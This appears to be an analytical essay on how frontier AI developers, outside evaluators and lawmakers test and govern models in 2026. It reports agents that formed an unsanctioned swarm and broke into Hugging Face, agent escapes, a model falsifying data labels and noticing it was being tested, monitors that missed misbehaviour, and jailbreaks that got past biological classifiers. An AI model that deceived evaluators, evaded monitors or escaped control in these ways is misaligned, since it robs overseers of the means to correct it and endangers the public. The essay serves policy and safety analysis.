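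METR had already tried assessing models over a set period, whether or not a company was about to release one. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and any of the companies could withdraw silently. They also told METR how their staff used AI agents and how they monitored those agents.

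METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed against the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one robust enough to withstand a company's efforts to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months.

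The Hugging Face break-in came four months later and partly fits this description. People at OpenAI had started the runs, so the agents had permission to run, but nobody knew that they had organised themselves into what some of them called a "swarm", which lasted from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day the alert came, so the swarm was not robust in METR's sense. One case can't confirm METR's forecast, but it shows that METR was examining a relevant risk.

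Unlike product testing, assessing a whole company includes both models that will never go on sale and the way the company oversees its models. Internal Model 1's weaknesses mattered so much because the monitors didn't cover the tests and the first warnings didn't reach the right people. No test of the model would have revealed either problem. An assessor might have found both quickly by asking which activities the monitors covered and who could stop a run.

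A model can be built, cause serious trouble and go out of use between two assessments. The training runs that led to Internal Model 1 began in May and June, and OpenAI took the model out of use after the July break-in. METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026. More frequent assessments would narrow the gap, but outside testers are already short of time. Some told Axios that companies now give them days with a new model instead of weeks.

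Replacing release tests with company-wide assessments would also remove the link between a test result and a decision about release. A bad result before release gives the people deciding a reason to say no. If a company learns from a company-wide assessment that its agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, it has no release to hold back. To act on the finding, it would have to restrict agents its own staff rely on every day, or slow its research until the monitoring caught up.

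## Do test results decide what developers do?

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever its protections fell behind its models. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Between those dates, one threshold made the company act, but the higher thresholds required protections that Anthropic didn't think it could build in time.

The fullest inside account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), in which Holden Karnofsky gave his own reasons for changing Anthropic's policy on the day the new version came out. Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, worked with METR on the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. Because he is defending a decision he spent a year pushing for, his admissions are more useful than his justifications.

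### The threshold that worked

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on the protections that its policy required at the third safety level. It felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping a novice make a biological weapon was low. Under the policy, that was enough reason to switch on the protections, even though Anthropic hadn't shown that the models could give such help.

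The most important protection was a set of classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and answers and block them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would never have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these subjects without something like the policy. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy, but much of the later work fell to other staff. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep their running costs low. Others dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and checked that partner companies offering the models ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous, but they cooperated because there was a public goal and a senior officer responsible for it.

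Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought the protections met its standard. Karnofsky says that when someone later proposed loosening a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

People disagree about how much the filters achieve. One critic, replying to Karnofsky online, estimated that almost anyone could get a dangerous answer out of any model with about ten hours' work, which is little for someone seriously building a weapon. The critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover. Someone from the team behind that example acknowledged the mistake and added that the team had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours' work, and had reported the flaw, which was then fixed. That is also little work compared with making a weapon, but sending suspicious requests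 for 40 hours gives the company's monitors many chances to notice.

The policy had a more mixed effect on security. Staff disagreed about what the third level required. Some thought even expert employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets the weaker reading even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He also worries that concentrating on the weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

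### The grey zone

More than nine months after Anthropic switched on the protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite extensive work that included a large randomised trial. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", where a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince a broad audience that it is high. He expects developers to spend a long time there.

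The 2023 plan did not allow for such a zone. Even under METR's exception for companies whose rivals raced ahead, a company had to tell the authorities that the danger was immediate. That assumes a company will know it has reached a dangerous level at about the time it can prove this to a government. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold where both happen.

Kestrel, the fictional developer, tests its model on 20 simulated networks and has a 50% threshold. Using ordinary 95% intervals, it could say with confidence that the model was below the threshold only if the model entered five networks or fewer, and above it only if the model entered 15 or more. Any result from 6 to 14 would be inconclusive. With 200 networks, the inconclusive range would be 87 to 113, a much smaller share of the total. More networks would reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't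 show whether the simulations resemble a real water company's network. Anthropic's uncertainty in 2025 seems to have been mostly of this second kind, about how well scores on written questions predict performance in a laboratory.

What a company does in the grey zone depends largely on how much a precaution would hurt its business. Classifiers are a nuisance, but a company can run them and still sell its model. If it halted development, it could lose its place in the industry, and it would have no evidence to show outsiders that halting was justified. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in today's political climate, it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He may be right, but this is a guess about politics that no leading developer has tested.

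### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The next thresholds in the old policy concerned more serious help with weapons and the automation of AI research. People generally understood that if a model crossed them, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security in place by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the strongest grade of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

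According to Karnofsky, the approaching thresholds also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. He says everyone knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold could be extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to say that protections were on track. But he doesn't think the company made an unreasonable judgment.

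This testimony is valuable because it embarrasses his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted, and he gives no example of a judgement that the pressure altered. The mechanism is still believable, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. In the grey zone the evidence fits either answer, so people who would lose years of work under one answer will tend to find the other more convincing. A severe penalty for crossing a threshold works well if the measurement is precise, but it gives the company a reason to interpret a vague measurement generously.

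Version 3 of the policy removed most of the penalty:

| Situation | Original policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections aren't ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic pauses training | Anthropic may go ahead, but has to explain its reasoning in a risk report |
| Rivals carry on without similar limits | Anthropic warns that it may revise its main commitments | The risk report compares Anthropic's models and protections with those of rivals, and describes what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation |
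| Setting goals for protections | Anthropic works out what would make the risk low | A published roadmap lists goals that are ambitious but achievable |

Anthropic has kept the demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says governments should enforce them. The old policy required documents arguing that Anthropic met a standard, whereas a risk report only has to describe how much risk there is. Karnofsky thinks the company will find it easier to be honest when an honest answer wouldn't force it to shut down.

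### Was it ever a commitment?

The critic who had disputed the jailbreak figures, whom other commenters call Oli, wrote a long, angry reply to Karnofsky's post. Oli had asked Anthropic employees more than a dozen times what stopped the company from racing ahead, and they had answered that its policy bound it in advance. Oli thinks the new version breaks that promise, and that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can delete the condition whenever it likes. Oli compares this to a website that promises never to share a user's private messages, then a week later uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy and shares them all.

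Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier statements Oli had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining what the policy said at the time, and that it was perfectly clear about when the company would pause. He was right about the text, but his reply doesn't answer someone who wanted to know what Anthropic would actually do.

Oli also thinks the idea set the field back a great deal, because talented people worked on evaluations, or on persuading companies to adopt conditional policies, when they could have argued for direct limits on AI development. Oli now considers if-then commitments dead: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." Taken literally, this is too strong, since most of the frameworks that METR compared in 2025 stated conditions for holding back a release or halting development. But if a company can revise those conditions when its models are close to meeting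 them, their presence in a framework is weak evidence of what the company will do.

Karnofsky replies that the main goal was always to make companies hurry with their protections and to try out practices that regulators could later require of everyone, not to bring about a voluntary pause. METR's 2023 guide and his own primer both included exceptions for when rivals raced ahead. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer promise, and he takes a good share of the responsibility for the change. He denies that the company can revise its policy on a whim, pointing out that this revision took him a year.

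His more important argument is that the old promise would have failed anyway. He doesn't believe a document like this will make any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and his own employer, unilaterally slow down by much. A company that adopted the promise for show would drop it as soon as keeping it hurt the company. In the meantime, he says, the prospect of public embarrassment, annoyed managers and bad performance reviews makes staff act, even without a threat to stop training.

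Oli has the better case on the history. Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it had required a sacrifice as large as a long pause, and many people had relied on it. Oli had warned for years that no company could meet the security standard. It is harder to say whether the softer policy can still influence Anthropic. Karnofsky's best evidence is the work on jailbreaks, but Anthropic did that work while the threat of a halt was still formally in place. It therefore can't show whether a roadmap alone would have been enough, which Karnofsky calls an open question.

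### A "Critical" model at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

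Reaching this level required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI then released the model with them. For this threshold, at least, the rule changed how the company released the model but did not prevent the release. The new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's willingness to use that much more computing power shows that it is not ignoring its test results.

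But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its model approached the threshold. It could have had innocent reasons, since a company learns a lot about a rule when it first has to apply it. For a time, it was also unclear who at OpenAI was applying the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

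Developers slowed down in 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). In September, after another agent escaped, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). An escape is easier to act on than a test score because nobody can dispute that it happened, but the thresholds were supposed to prevent escapes.

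OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes an approach that relies less on a single decision before release, with protections at each stage of a model's life. OpenAI says it contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff start to use them, and adds defences against misuse when customers get access.

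### When the model passes every test

A test is "saturated" when models score so high that the scores no longer distinguish them. If Kestrel's next two models each enter all 20 networks, their scores will be identical even if the second model is far more dangerous than the first.

Saturation wouldn't matter for a threshold as low as Kestrel's 50%, because a score of 20 out of 20 clearly crosses it. But it matters when a company uses an easier test to rule out a harder ability. If a model can't do a day's work for a researcher, the company can assume that it can't replace the whole research department. Once the model can do the day's work, the test no longer rules out that it could replace the department, but doesn't show that it can. Saturation therefore leaves the developer in the grey zone, without a test that can settle the question. Harder tests would help, but they cost more to build,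 and each generation of models saturates them sooner.

Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any field. By February 2026, most of its tests of independent work were saturated, so its judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

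METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer choices and Anthropic's framing of the questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Excluding it leaves 15 answers to that question, and even if all 15 had been "no", up to about 18% of similar employees could still have said "yes". A larger survey would fix that, but it would still measure what staff believe about the model rather than what the model can do.

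METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and so had not considered that AI might speed research up enormously well before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field, neither of which Anthropic had given as a reason. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's document.

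### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has reported on the risk from misalignment several times, and its estimate has gradually risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 very low, but not fully negligible. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it again wrote "very low", but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models and that it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep the risk low. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", though the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

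The assessment's rating rests on an argument with eight main claims rather than on a score that crossed a threshold. Among the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is small, and that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned in nearly everything it does without anyone having noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

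Several weaker pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of four pieces of evidence had a one in five chance of missing a badly misaligned model. If those chances were independent, all four would miss it only once in 625 cases. If all four depended on the model not recognising tests, they could fail together as often as one time in five. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. The strength of the conclusion depends on how much weight these two limitations deserve, which cannot be determined from test results.

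METR reviewed this part of the document in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

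Whether safety comes from monitoring or from the model's limits matters more than the change from "very low" to "low". Good monitoring might keep a stronger model safe too, but safety that comes from a model's limits disappears as the model improves, and Anthropic is working hard to improve its models. On METR's reading, the same methods could again produce a rating of "low" for a much more capable model when the real risk was higher.

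Outsiders have still learned a good deal from the reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of the exercise at first. Anthropic revealed many things it didn't have to, some of them alarming, and he found the 186 pages moderately reassuring, assuming the company hadn't left out the worst. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company will be franker when a bad answer doesn't automatically stop its work.

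### A threshold at twice the speed

The August document also gave a numerical threshold for automated research: a doubling in the pace of AI progress compared with the time before AI helped. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous report, along with the one for new biological and chemical weapons. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the risk as low. The trading site Webull reported that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

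The version METR saw was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

In November METR published two documents about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more of the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is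 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The range is too wide to determine from an estimate of 1.97 whether the company is above or below 2. The answer could also depend on how the threshold is worded. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, though not necessarily all. If progress had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. The company would then have crossed a threshold that counts all progress, but not one that counts only AI's contribution. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for it, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

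An early-warning threshold is supposed to give notice while there is still time to act. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, and it estimates that progress in those weeks was unusually fast. Other developers and outside testers have the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

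When a company relies on its own judgement instead of a test score, outsiders can check that judgement only if they can see the evidence behind it. Anthropic removed from its published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their AI research, which is a serious concern. For automated research, competitors would most like to read the same evidence that would show whether a company has crossed its threshold. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are currently too general for anybody to verify or disprove, and that the world needs far more published evidence before it can agree on standards.

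## Who checks the tests, and does the law require them?

METR could question Anthropic's account of its own research speed only because Anthropic let METR see the figures. No American law required the company to share them, and developers can usually refuse outside scrutiny.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They can examine every version of a model from the first days of training, and they decide which results to publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes risk assessment as the job of internal teams, whose work outside testers can "complement and support". The Forum's members are developers, so this is their view of how much outside testing they need.

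### Who else gets to test?

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains what outside testers agree to, with excerpts from their contracts. OpenAI offers all of them payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, doesn't charge developers for its evaluations. When a test requires it, OpenAI provides a version of the model with fewer safeguards or lets testers read the model's unedited reasoning.

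In return, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpts define the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, so a tester could publish little without permission. One excerpt exempts results from the public version of the model. A tester under that clause could repeat a blocked test after the release and publish the result, but customers would already have the model.

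British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, which publishes under its own name and has released a report on its own mistakes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. Companies have let it test models with their safeguards off, but no British law requires them to. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also works with developers by agreement.

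### METR's terms

METR obtained the right to publish its early 2026 assessment of four companies without their approval. Some earlier agreements had required approval. This time it sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes.

Each company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company left. The companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

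Because its work depends on good relationships with companies, METR also chose to set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. A reader commented online that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right, since METR can't do this kind of work without access, whereas a company would lose only some credibility by going without METR. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

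When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let the review appear and removed nothing. The review was severe, so the veto can't have softened it much. But an unused veto can still have an effect, because a reviewer who knows about it may choose milder words.

### Three days with a new model

Outside testers often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous and less certain, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

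Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes a recent evaluation in which Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, it also mentioned being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

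With more time, Apollo could have rebuilt its scenarios and investigated anything odd. Some of the agent runs behind the summer's incidents lasted 34 hours. In three days, a tester who noticed something strange at the end of such a run would have time to repeat it only once.

Time doesn't solve every problem with testing. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored near the maximum on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability and beat the human baselines, so the tests now reveal little about the limits of what it can do. When Apollo asked the model whether it was being evaluated, the model wrote a greeting to the evaluators reading its reasoning.

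### What became of "employee-like access"?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Later that month, Apollo Research made the case for this level of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

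OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
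| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may test its monitors again | Chooses its own priorities, but within an agreed run and agreed access |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity | Monitors and debugs training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

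Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish results about internal models. This is the most serious restriction, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one.

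NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, a condition few people with a complaint about their employer would accept. Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of leaving companies to police themselves.

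OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

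Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a jailbreak, which criminals could copy, but harder to justify for a finding that a company monitors its agents badly, because it would mostly protect the company. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether the approach of Anthropic's programme will create meaningful oversight.

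### Does access produce evidence?

An assessor with the same access as an employee may still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this argument, and Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra illustrate it. One kind of deception fell about two hundredfold, but Apollo still couldn't tell from this whether the model was better aligned. Access yields evidence when the assessor has a claim to check and a method that would give a different result if the claim were false.

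Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Accountants can audit a company's books because they have agreed on what profit is. But nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

That is a good argument against certificates of safety but a weaker one against access, because researchers are unlikely to develop better methods without seeing real training runs. With access, they could also answer some useful questions now. For example, staff at Apollo or METR wouldn't need a theory of alignment to find out which activities OpenAI's monitors cover.

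### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public signs that outside findings had changed anything. They collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned a particular model or developer, and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

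In the study, 179 findings met the criteria for significant risk. The researchers checked whether the company had responded to each with a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

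The 86% figure may overstate how many findings companies ignored, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the tester counts as not having responded. Anthropic's repair to its biological filters after outsiders got past them, for example, would count as a response only if the company had announced it and said what prompted it. The sample also leaves out findings that testers gave a company privately before a release, which may be the ones companies act on most. OpenAI, for instance, says that outside reviewers changed how it tested gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and that it published which of their suggestions it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

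The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety. In 154 cases, nobody outside the company can tell from public documents whether the finding made any difference. Without that information, testers don't know whether to test again, and governments don't know whether to step in.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most to the leading developers as of December 2026. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing models before release.

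| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that put a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Those that volunteer |
| Testing | The developer chooses its tests and discloses its methods and results | Compulsory, including adversarial testing | Voluntary federal review |
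| Internal use | Covered, through regular summaries sent to the state | Mostly not covered unless the model also goes on the market | Not covered by a review before release |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining |

The differences matter even for a small company. If Kestrel, the fictional developer, earned $200 million a year and trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, California's SB 53 would impose no requirements on it, but Kestrel would have to test the model to sell it in Europe.

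SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty. The law doesn't set a threshold of danger or require an outside tester. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore permits changes like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which the company explained the same day.

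*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of California's law as producing evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own protections and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The paper acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

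Incident reporting needs to improve, because SB 53 leaves doubt about whether a developer must report an event like the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, the year's best-known incident. The law makes developers report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether that test was designed to elicit what they did.

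The EU's AI Act is stricter on testing, and its fines are far larger. A developer with $30 billion in yearly turnover could be fined $900 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Act lets the European Commission impose these fines from August 2026.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A company could therefore treat three days of access as appropriate until the Commission disagreed.

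It's unclear whether the EU's testing rules or a review before release would have covered OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company never meant to sell. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But these summaries can cover only what the company looked for, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests in which its agents misbehaved.

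The federal arrangements are the hardest to judge. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government uses an unpublished framework to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. After the group Protect Democracy sued, the government handed over 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus thinks they reveal very little. Without the framework, outsiders can't check what counts as a bad result or what happens after one. A company might also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review if the reviewers can influence the release of its model.

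### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its embedded assessors. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times.

The suit tests another way of controlling developers, in which the state requires no evaluations but holds a company liable for harm afterwards. Liability can cover harm from an internal research model as easily as harm from a product. It also gives developers a reason to take precautions that legislators didn't think of.

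The state and OpenAI will probably dispute whether the company should have foreseen the attack. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed warning signs in May, which helps the state's case. OpenAI can reply that the agents exploited flaws it didn't know about, and that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also lost control of agents during tests that year. If every careful organisation made the same mistake, OpenAI looks less negligent, though the whole industry may have been careless.

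Even if California won, two problems would remain. Damages can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for them, it created the sort of record that a plaintiff would want. A company that fears lawsuits may search less unless a law requires the search or reduces the penalty for companies that report what they find.

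### Should outside testing be compulsory?

California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The usual objections are that audits would cost too much, expose secrets and require more experts than there are.

Cost is the weakest objection for large developers. Six people working for four months, as Apollo's team will, would cost $1 million even at $500,000 a year each, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Who pays matters more, because a tester that is chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be gentle if it wants more work. METR was careful with companies even without a fee. Regulators could instead collect a levy from developers and assign the testers.

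Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that testers need to keep their questions private as much as developers need to guard their systems. A developer that sees the questions could train a model on them, and later scores would then mean little.

Outside tests can also be dangerous, as the summer's incidents showed. OpenAI wants companies and outside testers to work together to improve the standards for test environments. A law that required more of these tests would put models with reduced safeguards on more machines, so it would also have to set security standards for testers, and fewer organisations would then qualify.

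The shortage of testers is already visible. Of the 18 entries in Apollo's list of assessments, 13 concern OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has now chosen Apollo again. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' reports. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophe. A legal requirement for testing would create paid careers in it, but might produce hasty, formulaic audits until enough people had the skills.

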